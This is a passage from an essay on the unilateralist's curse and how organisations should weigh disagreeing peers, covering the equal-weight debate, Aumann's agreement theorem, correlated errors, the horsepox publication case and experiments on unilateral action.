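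Elga explains a similar case, in which two friends reach answers of $28 and $280, by what the person would have expected beforehand. Someone who finds a friend's answer absurd is usually right to do so. But if the friend finds the other answer just as absurd, and each of them has been wrong in about half of such clashes, they are equals again. Bogardus, in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, accepts equal weight but finds both Christensen's and Elga's explanations of these cases inadequate.

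An organisation that finds a peer's answer absurd should be able to say why. If a peer objects that a campaign will cost £40 million when the figure in the plan is £400,000, the peer has probably misread it, and a short message can clear this up. But if a peer warns that legislators will respond by blocking another bill, the organisation may find this absurd only because it has never dealt with those legislators.

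### The case for trusting good reasoning

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) argues that the independence principle leaves out how well each person reasoned this time. Just as one of two equally good chess players can win a game, one of two equally good judges may evaluate the evidence better on a given occasion. Kelly concludes that the judge who did so can reasonably keep their view.

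In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), Kelly imagines two peers who study the same evidence for a hypothesis. One gives it a probability of 80% and the other 20%, and 20% is the right response to the evidence. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly accepts that the second person may have to move a little, but he finds it implausible that both must move equally far when only one of them has understood the evidence.

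Thomas Kelly points out that after two disagreeing peers talk, they have the original evidence as well as their two opinions. If they simply split the difference, the original evidence no longer affects the result. Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, holds that they should base their beliefs on both the original evidence and the opinions.

In another of Kelly's examples, the evidence supports a probability of only 30%, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they follow the equal-weight view, they settle on 80%, which is reasonable on that view even though the evidence points the other way. Two organisations that have both overlooked the same clause in a bill could talk themselves into a campaign in this way. They would do better to reread the bill than to average their estimates.

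Christensen replies that nobody can safely ignore signs of their own error, even when they happen to be right. Suppose 17 other diners, all expert at mental arithmetic, agree on $45. It would be grossly irrational to remain just as sure of $43, even if $43 turned out to be correct. He also imagines a doctor who works out a dose and then learns that somebody had earlier given her a drug that causes mistakes in such calculations in 99% of people. She must ask a colleague to check the dose, even if she is in the 1% it doesn't affect. He accepts that good reasoning counts for something, because if both parties refuse to move, the one who misread the evidence has made two mistakes and the other only one.

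The two sides also disagree about whether it matters that somebody actually objects. Kelly gives the example of Newcomb's problem, a decision puzzle that divides philosophers into two camps. If a tyrant killed everyone in one camp, the survivors would all agree, but the arguments would be no different. He concludes that the arguments should settle the question, not the number of people who accept them. Christensen answers that people already know they might be wrong, but an actual objection from a peer is evidence that they are.

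Kelly still gives other people's opinions some weight. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (Jaksland, 2022) describes a later example of Kelly's in which 50 people judge a question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. If they split 30 to 20, the majority has a more than 98% chance of being right. On a view like this, a large and independent majority can justify confidence as well as doubt.

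Philosophers have not settled how much weight a peer's disagreement deserves. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* defends something close to equal weight against Kelly. *More hope for conciliationism* describes why the problem is hard: people who change their view after a peer disagrees seem to ignore the original evidence, while people who keep it seem to ignore the evidence that they have made a mistake.

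Kelly's position is hard for an organisation to put into practice. An organisation can't follow the rule "move less if you reasoned well", because one that reasoned badly usually believes it reasoned well. If both parties to a disagreement apply the rule, both will give their own judgement extra weight.

An organisation that gives its own reading more weight than a peer's is more likely to take a harmful action. Suppose that two organisations could each take an action with V = −1, and that their readings have independent errors, as in the five-organisation example. As before, the chance that at least one acts is 29% if each relies on its own reading alone, and 8% if they share their readings and weight them equally. If they share them but each gives its own a weight of 75%, the chance is 17%. Compared with equal weighting, this lowers the chance that both miss a good action (V = +1) from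 8% to 4%, but that is a smaller change than the rise in the chance of a harmful one.

The organisation should therefore start by giving a peer's view the same weight as its own if, before the disagreement, it judged the peer equally reliable. Kelly's argument gives it a good reason to recheck the evidence, as the friends at the restaurant can recheck their sums with a calculator. If it then finds a specific mistake in the peer's reasoning, it has a reason besides its own confidence to prefer its own answer, and the peer will probably agree once shown the mistake.

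### Why ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out lasting disagreement. If two people start with the same prior probabilities, update them correctly on whatever each learns, and have common knowledge of each other's present probabilities for some event, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition, because each person must know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, know that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

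The proof considers all the situations that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. If the first person's probability for the event is 40%, it must be 40% in every one of these situations, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The event's average probability across all of them is therefore also 40%. By the same argument, the second person's probability must equal the event's average probability across these situations. Both people start from the same prior, so this average is the same for both, and the second person's probability must be 40% too.

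Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how two people can reach this point just by taking turns telling each other their probabilities. If there are finitely many things each might have learned, they agree after a finite number of rounds. The following example works the same way.

A legislature will vote in one of the next nine weeks, all equally likely. A campaign will help only if the vote is in week 3 or 4, because an earlier vote leaves too little time and a later one clashes with the budget. Organisation A will learn whether the vote is in weeks 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Organisation B will learn whether it is in weeks 1–4, weeks 5–8 or week 9. Each knows which periods the other can tell apart. The vote will be in week 1, so A learns that it is in weeks 1–3 and puts the chance that the campaign will help at 1/3. B learns that it is in weeks 1–4 and puts the chance at 1/2.

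1. A announces 1/3. It would have announced 0 if the vote were in weeks 7–9, so B can rule those weeks out. But B already knew that the vote was in weeks 1–4, so it stays at 1/2.
2. B announces 1/2. It would have announced 0 if the vote were in week 5 or later, so A learns that it is in weeks 1–4. A already knew that it was in weeks 1–3, so it stays at 1/3.
3. A announces 1/3 again. If A had known only that the vote was in weeks 4–6, it would have concluded after B's announcement that it must be in week 4, and would have announced 100%. B now knows that the vote is in weeks 1–3, and it moves to 1/3.

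When A repeats its first estimate after hearing B's, B learns that hearing it did not change A's estimate. A peer's answer deserves more weight if the peer still disagrees after considering the organisation's estimate.

Two organisations can agree without having used all their information. Suppose a campaign will succeed if two committee chairs hold the same view of it, and fail otherwise. Organisation A knows the first chair's view and organisation B knows the second's, and each chair was equally likely to be for or against. Both organisations put the chance of success at 50%, so they agree at once, and repeating their estimates would teach them nothing. If they told each other what they knew, they would know for certain whether the campaign would succeed. Peers should therefore exchange reasons as well as numbers, even when the numbers match.

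### What goes wrong between real organisations

Real organisations do not meet Aumann's conditions. They make reasoning mistakes, and each knows that the other does. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people facing the unilateralist's curse have the same priors, or that everyone's honest estimates can easily become common knowledge. A peer may also slant its answer.

Kelly adds that Aumann's theorem does not cover the kind of disagreement he is discussing, in which peers have the same evidence but interpret it differently. In Aumann's setting, people share a prior, and another person's opinion matters because it reveals evidence that one lacks. If they also had the same evidence and reasoned correctly, they would agree immediately.

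Finding the source of a disagreement can still help an organisation. If two organisations share a goal and have told each other everything they know, but still disagree, one of them has made a mistake, one is not being candid, or they started from different priors. They can look for a mistake by going through the calculations together, and compare priors by asking each other how often campaigns of this kind succeed.

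The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2006 that differences in priors need a justification. In his view, to keep a prior that differs from someone else's, a person has to believe that the process that produced their own was connected to the truth in a way that the other person's was not. Two people who agree closely enough about the origins of their priors must therefore have the same priors. Elga notes that this condition resembles the equal-weight view.

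Suppose former lobbyists founded one organisation and former scientists another. The lobbyists expect most campaigns to succeed, and the scientists expect most to fail. Each group can see that it would probably share the other's expectations if its members had had the other's careers. The difference in careers justifies a difference in priors only if one career taught people more about campaigns. The lobbyists might have worked on 30 campaigns, of which 20 succeeded. That record is a good reason for their prior, but they can share it with the scientists, who should then become more optimistic too. If neither group can offer such evidence, neither should give its own prior more weight than the other's.

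### Disagreements about values

A peer may also say no because it wants something different, in which case its answer is weaker evidence of whether the action would serve the organisation's own goal. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, some of which presumably protect a country's own interests, while others may reflect a different estimate of what would serve the common good. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, on the grounds that the resolution would impede peace talks. Other countries could examine that claim about consequences, but nobody could have learned it from the vote alone.

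Suppose an animal welfare group scores the digital minds campaign at −3 on the scale from −10 to +10. When asked why, it says it expects a benefit of 5 for digital minds but a loss of 8 for animals, because donors would switch causes. An organisation that cares only about digital minds should count this answer as +5. One that also cares about animals should check whether it has overlooked the effect on donors.

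Yes-or-no answers lose value in the same way. Suppose a peer opposes 40% of all campaigns on principle, whether or not they would achieve their goal, and judges the rest correctly 75% of the time. It will reject 55% of the good campaigns and 85% of the bad ones. A rejection from this peer divides the odds that a campaign is good by only about 1.5, compared with 3 for a peer that considers only the goal.

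The following questions help to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart.

| Question to the peer | Answer that suggests different facts | Answer that suggests different values |
|---|---|---|
| If the campaign had exactly the effects we expect, would you support it? | Yes | No |
| Whether or not it is worthwhile, how many legislators would it win over? | A very different forecast from ours | Much the same forecast as ours |
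| What finding would change your mind? | A particular poll or count of votes | None |
| Would you still object if our goal were the only one that mattered? | Yes | No |

The organisation should also ask these questions of peers who support the action, because their support may also come from different values. A group that wants publicity may favour a campaign it expects to fail.

Facts and values are often harder to separate than they appear in the table. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about many related questions, such as whether humans have souls and what role rights play in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she does not regard Beth as a peer on abortion, however intelligent and well informed Beth is. The equal-weight view therefore does not require Ann to give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own.

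Critics object that this allows people to listen only to those who already agree with them. Elga replies that people should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view requires much more deference than most people show. If Ann and Beth agreed on most related questions and differed only on abortion and a few closely linked ones, Ann might well have to treat Beth as a peer.

The objection is serious for an organisation eager to act, because the organisation can easily attribute every critic's disagreement to a difference in values. It should judge a peer's reliability separately for each question. A group with very different politics may be unreliable on whether digital minds matter morally but very reliable on how the finance committee will vote.

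### When a small concession changes the decision

Christensen describes two doctors who have studied the same patient and the same research. One is 65% confident in diagnosis A and 35% in diagnosis B, and the other's confidence is the reverse. The two diagnoses require different treatments, and the one for A is extremely painful. Some philosophers think that both opinions can be reasonable, so neither doctor has to change their mind. Christensen answers that the first doctor can't very well tell her colleague that his opinion has just as much support as hers, and then put the patient through the pain based on her own.

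If the doctors give each other equal weight, each diagnosis has a probability of 50%, and the pain is a good reason to choose the treatment for B. Even if the first doctor gives her colleague's opinion only a third of the weight, her confidence in A falls to 55%. If she had started at 95%, equal weight would have left her at 65%, and she could still have recommended the treatment for A.

An organisation can calculate how much weight it would have to give a peer's estimate to change its decision. Suppose both have read the same evidence, and the organisation estimates the action's value at +a while the peer estimates it at −b. The weighted average of the two estimates is zero when the peer's share of the weight is a / (a + b). The table uses a peer estimate of −0.4.

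| Organisation's estimate | Peer's weight at which the decision changes | Result if the peer gets 25% | Result if the peer gets 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 20% | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| +0.3 | 43% | +0.13 | −0.05 |
| +0.6 | 60% | +0.35 | +0.10 |
| +1.5 | 79% | +1.03 | +0.55 |

The organisation should hold back at +0.1 even if it gives the peer much less weight than itself, and go ahead at +0.6 and above even if it gives the peer equal weight. The philosophical dispute affects the decision only at +0.3, where both results are close to zero, so neither choice has a large expected advantage. In that case, if the action is hard to reverse, the organisation should wait and look for the fact behind the disagreement.

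Several peers who disagree are much harder to outweigh than one. If an organisation estimates +1.5 and four peers each estimate −0.4, the equally weighted average is −0.02, so the organisation should hold back unless the four have all made the same mistake.

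## When the peers share the same biases

Suppose four peers answer the letter about the digital minds campaign without speaking to each other, and all four favour starting this year. Each relied on the same poll, which overstated public support because the pollsters worded one question badly. All four answers rest on the same mistake, so they don't give the organisation four independent reasons to go ahead. Asking forty more organisations that trust the poll would not reveal the mistake.

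### Counting the judgements

The error correlation, ρ, measures how far two organisations' errors move together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. We can treat each organisation's error as the sum of a part shared by all of them and a private part. If the whole error has a variance of 1, the shared part has a variance of ρ and the private part 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the two parts have the same typical size.

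Averaging n readings shrinks only the private part, so the error of the average has a variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

The average of m independent readings would have an error variance of 1/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent judgements that would be as informative as n correlated ones:

effective number of judgements = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, because averaging more readings does not remove the error they share. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and derived upper limits on the set's precision.

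| Organisations, including the one that asks | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1.25 |

At ρ = 0.5, the organisation can get the equivalent of at most two independent judgements. One of these is its own, so any number of such peers is worth no more than one fully independent peer.

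The effective number also replaces n in the pooled estimate, which becomes m × (average reading) / (m + 1). Suppose five readings average +0.8. If they are independent, the estimate is +0.67 and the chance that the action is good is 95%. At ρ = 0.5, the estimate falls to +0.5 and the chance to 79%, not far above the 71% for a single reading of +0.8. An organisation that overlooks the correlation will be much too confident, and even more so if it then extremises the result.

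These figures also affect whom to ask. Suppose the organisation can consult a close ally that is as accurate as itself and whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with its own. Their two judgements have an effective number of 2/1.8, or 1.11, so the ally adds 0.11 of an independent judgement. An independent outsider whose typical error is three times as large would add the same amount, 1/9. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) credits Clemen and Winkler with a formula for what an extra expert adds when that expert is correlated with the existing ones.

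### A weaker curse and a much weaker remedy

Correlated errors make the unilateralist's curse less severe, because five organisations that tend to make the same mistakes are less likely to include one that misjudges a harmful action as good. But correlation also makes the average of their estimates less accurate, and this effect is larger. The table shows how often the five organisations in the example take a harmful action with V = −1 when their errors are correlated.

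| Error correlation | Each acts on its own reading | All act on the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 14% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

Pooling divides the risk by more than 40 when errors are independent, and by about four at ρ = 0.5. In the last row, the five organisations are in effect one organisation, so their number doesn't raise the risk and pooling doesn't lower it.

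Pooling is still worthwhile at ρ = 0.5, but it leads the five to miss good actions more often than before. They would miss a good action (V = +1) about 10% of the time if they acted on the average, compared with 1.5% if each acted alone.

### An error in the same direction

A shared bias is an error that all the organisations consulted make in the same direction. In any single case, it either favours the action or counts against it. The table averages over many cases of both kinds.

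Suppose all five organisations overrate this kind of action by 1 unit, and its true value is −1. Their estimates are then centred on zero, so each is positive half the time. The average is also positive half the time, however many estimates it includes. Pooling still lowers the chance that someone acts from 97% to 50%, because the organisations no longer decide separately, but the pooled decision is no better than a coin toss.

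Meanwhile, the result looks more and more precise. An organisation that pools 100 such readings and believes them independent will think its estimate has a typical error of 0.1. The estimate will be close to zero, but the true value will be one unit lower.

If the action is only mildly harmful, with V = −0.5, consulting more peers makes the decision worse. The same bias of +1 puts the typical reading at +0.5. One organisation alone would wrongly approve the action 69% of the time, while an average of five readings would be positive 87% of the time and an average of twenty 99%. A typical average of +0.5 would also make the action seem 85% likely to be good after five readings and over 98% likely after twenty. Averaging more readings brings the result closer to the typical reading, which helps only if that reading has the same sign as V.

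### Why separate judgements can still fail together

Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Independent Opinions?* (2013) explains how people who never influence each other can still have related opinions. It distinguishes causal independence, in which one person's opinion has no effect on another's, from probabilistic independence, in which one person's opinion gives no information about another's. Two opinions can be causally independent but not probabilistically independent if they have a common cause.

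Their example is a jury whose members think better of the defendant when the weather is sunny. Suppose the defendant is innocent. If we learn that one juror believes this, we should think it more likely that the day is sunny, and so more likely that a second juror believes it too, even if the two have never spoken. The jurors' opinions are independent only if we hold every common cause fixed, including the weather, the evidence and whether the defendant is innocent.

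The truth belongs in that list because it leads competent organisations to agree. If one of them approves a plan, the plan is probably good, so the other is more likely to approve it too. Agreement alone is therefore no sign of bias, but it is worrying if two organisations tend to be wrong about the same plans.

Some correlation between votes does little harm to a majority decision. Bostrom and colleagues say that voting reduces bias only if the individual biases are at least partly independent. They cite Ladha (1992), who showed that a majority can be more reliable than the group's average member even when votes are correlated, provided the correlation is low enough. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, describes a similar result by Estlund, that if some voters partly follow an opinion leader, the effect is like making the group smaller.

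Higher correlation can make extra votes useless or harmful. Kaniovski (2008) found that adding members to a jury with positively correlated votes can make it less reliable until it reaches a certain size, after which further members help. If the votes are correlated because the members share misleading evidence, further members may never help. Suppose the evidence about a plan is sound in 60% of cases, and each organisation then judges correctly 95% of the time. In the other 40%, the evidence is misleading and each judges correctly only 45% of the time. Each organisation is therefore right 75% of the time overall. A majority of five is right 76% of the time, compared with 90% if the five judged independently. A majority of fifteen is right 74% of the time, and a majority of 101 only 66%.

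The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general tension between the two assumptions of Condorcet's theorem, competence and independence. In the example, the organisations are independent among the cases with misleading evidence, but in those cases they are more often wrong than right. Across all cases, they are competent but no longer independent. The encyclopedia concludes that very large groups are not infallible, though larger groups may still be more reliable under weaker assumptions.

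### Where the shared errors come from

Shared data is the easiest cause to find. If all the organisations use one poll, one database of past campaigns or one respected report, any mistake in it affects all of them. They may not know they share a source, because a figure can be repeated in several documents until its origin is no longer cited.

Bias from shared training is harder to notice than bias from shared data because training affects which questions people ask. Staff who learned to judge a campaign by its effect on public opinion may all overlook how legislators will react, even if they use different data. Shared methods, vocabulary or background assumptions can lead peers to the same mistake, just as relying on the same poll can.

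Shared funding can also produce shared biases, even if the funder pressures no one. A funder that believes in public campaigns will tend to support organisations that believe in them too. When one grantee consults the others, their agreement may partly reflect how the funder chose them. If grantees expect the funder to read their answers, they also face pressure to agree with its views.

Organisations with the same goal may also want the same conclusion to be true. Smith cites psychological research showing that people who already have convictions on a question do not weigh the evidence impartially. She argues that, on many questions, agreement among philosophers is therefore not even a preliminary reason to believe what they agree on. She does not extend this to other disciplines, where she thinks something offsets the bias. Advocates are in some ways closer to the philosophers, because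 they may wait years to learn whether a campaign did good, and may never find out.

Selection can create a shared bias even when everyone's errors were originally independent, because the sceptics may never have built the means to act. Suppose that national campaigns are harmful (V = −1) and that 100 organisations once considered developing the ability to run them, each with an independent reading of V. About 16 had positive readings and hired lobbyists, while the other 84 turned to different work.

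Years later, one of the 16 asks four of the others about a campaign, and each still relies on its old reading. All four approve, and their average reading is about +0.5, which is 1.5 units too high, though nobody has copied anyone or been careless. The organisation has consulted only peers that erred in the same direction as it did. Asking even a few of the 84 would have given it very different answers.

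### The horsepox case

In January 2018 the virologist David Evans, of the University of Alberta, and his colleagues published a paper describing how they had made horsepox virus in the laboratory. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to the smallpox virus. A worldwide vaccination campaign had wiped out smallpox by 1980. Tonix Pharmaceuticals paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox.

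Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. It partly fits. At least two journals did not want the paper before *PLOS One* accepted it, and Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, points out that a paper needs only one willing journal. However, Tonix had a commercial interest as well as a public aim.

Biosafety officers at the researchers' university approved the experiment. According to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018), Evans said that university lawyers checked whether publishing the paper would break any law, and consulted Canada's foreign affairs and public health agencies. But these checks addressed narrow questions. Inglesby argues that the greatest danger was the information in the paper, rather than a laboratory accident, which biosafety rules are meant to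 prevent. He also quotes Evans's view that the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of the steps involved.

The World Health Organization (WHO) committee that oversees all research on the remaining stocks of smallpox virus was probably best placed to judge that danger. Evans was a member. Inglesby writes that nobody sought the committee's approval and that it learned of the work only once it was complete, in November 2016. Evans told NPR that people at the WHO knew, because in 2015 he had told another WHO working group that he was discussing a possible contract of this kind, though disclosing a possible contract is not the same as asking for advice.

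*PLOS One* then sent the paper to a committee that reviews research with a risk of misuse. Its chair, Grant McFadden, was an expert on pox viruses and a member of the same WHO committee. He knew Evans well, and told NPR that "everyone in the pox virus community pretty much knows everyone else". He and about six colleagues discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks. They didn't consult any outside security experts because they felt they had enough expertise among themselves.

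Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* quotes the journal's account of the committee's review. The committee had to consider the risks, especially whether the study might provide new information that somebody could misuse to make smallpox virus. It concluded that the study used known methods and provided no new information specifically for that purpose, and agreed unanimously that the benefits of publication, particularly for vaccines, outweighed the risks.

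Defenders of the work make a reasonable case. McFadden said it built on published techniques and was a fairly minor technical advance. Evans thought it made no sense to put one virus off limits when biologists use the same technology everywhere else. In *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017) concluded that the experiment showed an ability scientists already assumed existed, and that such work would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some people. They still wanted rules that would make illicit attempts harder and easier to detect.

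Critics disputed the journal's assessment of both the risk and the benefit. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who had just joined the WHO committee, told NPR that the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. Pandora Report argued that the journal's committee had understated what was new and overstated the need for another vaccine, since the United States already had a safer one. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, objected that people with a profit motive were driving a difficult decision. He also thought it reasonable to ask why the journal could not hold back some details while others discussed them.

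Arturo Casadevall, the editor of another journal, objected that editors who understand the science do not necessarily know how to assess a security threat. People from one field can be very good at judging whether a technique is new and still share a blind spot about who might use it. Nobody has measured how correlated this committee's errors were, but at ρ = 0.5 seven unanimous answers contain less information than two independent ones. The committee may have reduced that information further by discussing the paper before deciding.

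This does not show that the committee was wrong. DiEuliis and her colleagues approached the question from biosecurity and were also less alarmed than the strongest critics, so a more varied committee might have voted to publish. Its approval would have been much better evidence than the actual committee's. Several worried outsiders wrote to the journal, but one committee member, Ron Atlas, did not see their letters until a few days before publication. He doubted that they would have changed his mind.

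Wider consultation might also have brought out in time that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held a natural sample of horsepox virus. Evans had found this out in 2014 but worried that forgotten restrictions on the sample could make it hard to sell a vaccine based on it. Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, told NPR that he did not know about the sample until February 2017, when the synthesis was complete, and that he would not have wanted to make the virus if he had known. Evans said he thought they had discussed it and that the confusion was probably his fault. Lederman later saw commercial advantages in the synthetic virus, so knowing about the sample might not have prevented the synthesis. But Inglesby argues that consulting outsiders at the design stage might have led the CDC to share the sample.

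### Finding out whether peers make the same mistakes

The best evidence of shared bias is a record of past judgements whose results are now known. Suppose an organisation and a peer each judged the same 40 plans, and each was wrong about 10 of them. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong about the same plan roughly 2.5 times. If this happened 7 times, the error correlation is about 0.6, and chance alone would produce that much overlap in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. Few organisations have judged 40 of the same plans, but even a handful of shared failures is worth examining. If three peers all expected the last two campaigns to succeed, and both failed for the same reason, the peers may all have missed that reason again when judging the new plan.

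The record can also show the direction of a shared bias. If the organisations have overrated their past campaigns by about 1 unit on average, the one deciding whether to act should subtract about 1 from the pooled reading before combining it with the prior. Further polling of the same peers would not have provided that correction.

Without a record, the organisation can check whether its peers cite the same sources, and give little extra weight to replies that do. It can also compare their reasons, since independent peers usually have somewhat different reasons for favouring or opposing a plan. Replies with identical wording often have a common origin.

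Unusually close agreement is a weaker clue. Shared error shifts all the readings together, so only the peers' private errors spread them out. If past experience suggests that each peer is typically wrong by 1 unit, but their five readings lie within 0.2 of each other, they are probably making much the same error. The readings may also be close by chance, so the organisation should check the peers' sources before discounting them.

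### Two kinds of independence

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes two things people mean by independent experts. The first is that each expert decides autonomously, instead of accepting a claim because another expert accepts it. Autonomous experts can still learn from a colleague's argument if they examine it. The second is that the experts have different perspectives, meaning different skills, knowledge and ways of investigating the question.

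Wright thinks that experts' independence and diversity are valuable for the same reason. A group that examines a claim from more relevant critical viewpoints is less likely to accept it by mistake, because somebody is more likely to notice the error. Wright calls this critical triangulation. If one expert defers to another, the group loses any objections the first would have found. If all the experts have the same training, they will raise few different objections even when none of them defers.

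When an organisation has followed a careful procedure, the second kind is usually the one missing. Separate written replies protect autonomy, but Wright notes that two experts with the same skills, institution and teachers will offer broadly similar perspectives even if they decide autonomously. In Wright's example, three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve assess how a policy will affect long-term unemployment. A group of one of those macroeconomists, an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist would be less likely than the original three to accept a false claim.

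Wright also shows that statistical independence is not valuable in itself. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén's proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable assumes that a more autonomous group and a more dependent one are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. But more dependent experts agree more often in general, so the assumption means that all their extra agreement is on false claims.

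Agreement between linked experts can be more or less reliable than agreement between independent ones, depending on whether the extra agreement is on true or false claims. As an invented example, suppose half of all claims are true, two independent experts both accept 36% of claims, and two closely linked experts both accept 48%. If each pair jointly accepts true claims amounting to 30% of the total, the independent pair is right about 83% of the claims it jointly accepts and the linked pair about 63%. If instead each pair jointly accepts false claims amounting to 6% of the total, the independent pair is still right 83% of the time, but the linked pair is right 88% of the time. Experts who combine what they know may agree more often because they have found the truth. The formula for the effective number avoids this problem because it holds each organisation's accuracy fixed and counts only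 correlation between errors.

### Adding people who would be wrong about different things

Adding one adviser with different biases can help more than adding many who share the group's biases. Five organisations with ρ = 0.5 have an effective number of 1.7. Adding an equally accurate outsider with independent errors raises it to 2.7, while adding a thousand more organisations like the first five would leave it below 2.

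The outsider's answer should also get three times the weight of any one of the five in the average, because each of the five provides only a third of an independent judgement. Suppose the five readings average +0.6 and the outsider's is −1.2. If the organisation treats all six as independent, its estimate is +0.26 and it would act. With the correct weights the estimate is −0.05, and it should hold back or look for the fact that explains the disagreement.

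The same reasoning applies when peers fall into several clusters. Suppose there are four clusters of five organisations, with a correlation of 0.8 inside each cluster and none between them. Consulting all twenty gives the equivalent of 4.8 independent judgements, while consulting one from each cluster gives 4. Pivato (2017) proves in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* that a suitable voting rule still converges on the correct answer despite significant correlation, as long as the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows.

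An obvious outside critic for the digital minds campaign would be someone who has argued publicly against such campaigns. The planners could also consult people the action would affect, such as legislative staff who would have to handle the issue or researchers whose work a political fight might disrupt. These people often know about drawbacks that the planners miss. Whether they should also have a vote is a separate question.

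The organisation can also keep the same peers but have them use different methods. One peer could estimate the campaign's effect from polling, and another could interview legislators without seeing the poll. A third could ignore the details of this campaign and use the base rate, which is how often comparable campaigns have succeeded. The base rate is useful because the planners' enthusiasm cannot affect the results of past campaigns. It can still mislead if the organisation chooses only famous successes for comparison.

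An outsider with a different perspective may know less, pursue another goal or misunderstand the plan. Wright accepts that people can dispute which perspectives are reasonable for a question, and that it is often hard to tell which of two groups covers more of them. An adviser chosen only for being different may add little except noise. However, the comparison with the close ally shows how much extra error an organisation can accept in exchange for independence.

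### Language models as extra advisers

An organisation that asks several AI language models to criticise its plan should not count each one as an independent peer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed. The test questions had known answers, so the 60% figure does not translate directly into a value of ρ for judgements about a campaign.

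A model may still find an arithmetic mistake or an omitted cost, which the organisation can check for itself. The model's overall assessment deserves less weight, particularly if only other models agree with it. Models can also make the judgements of human peers correlated. If four peers each ask the same model to assess the plan before they reply, its assessment influences all four answers. The organisation should therefore ask its peers whether they used a model and what they concluded without it.

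## What experiments show about acting alone and taking advice

The calculations so far assume that an organisation gives its peers' answers the weight they deserve, but experiments suggest that people often do not. They act on their own information too readily when others might know more, and when they receive advice they usually adjust their judgement only part of the way towards it. An organisation can therefore consult its peers carefully and still be almost as likely to make the mistake that the consultation was meant to prevent.

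### Testing the curse on policymakers, doctors and laypeople

The most direct evidence on the unilateralist's curse comes from Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. (Its first author, Joshua Lewis of New York University, is not the Lewis who wrote *Horsepox synthesis*.) The team ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and laypeople played economic games. In every case, any of several people could bring about an event. They shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

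Lewis and colleagues found two opposite tendencies. People often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also avoided being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes declined to act when acting seemed desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. The second made this less of a problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

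### A game with two boxes

One of the games is simple enough to analyse exactly. Baldava's *Unilateralist* describes a computer simulation of the fifth experiment, made for a course at the Santa Fe Institute. A prize of 1 cent or $1 is in box A or box B, with equal probability. The group must open box B if at least one player chooses it, and otherwise opens box A.

Each player privately receives a signal that points to one of the boxes. The signal's strength, between 51% and 100%, is the chance that it is right. A player with a 60% signal for B has some reason to choose B, and another player with a 95% signal for A could not stop them.

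Suppose everybody chooses B only on a signal for B with a strength of at least t. If all strengths from 50% to 100% are equally likely, a share 2(1 − t) of signals are strong enough, and these are wrong (1 − t)/2 of the time on average. When the prize is in A, each player therefore wrongly chooses B with probability (1 − t)². When it is in B, each player fails to choose B with probability t². For N players,

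chance of wrongly opening B = 1 − (1 − (1 − t)²)^N

chance of missing a prize in B = t^(2N)

The best shared threshold makes the average of these two chances as small as possible, which happens when

(1 − t)(2 − t)^(N − 1) = t^N

This gives 50% for one player and 67% for two. The percentage keeps rising with the number of players, as does the threshold for organisations that cannot communicate.

Baldava used the experiment's data to fit a formula for the thresholds people actually use. The table compares the formula's thresholds for the 1-cent prize with the best ones. The error rates are calculated from the two equations above, assuming all players use the same threshold.

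| Players | Fitted threshold | Best threshold | B wrongly opened: fitted / best | Prize in B missed: fitted / best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 74% | 17% / 19% | 19% / 17% |
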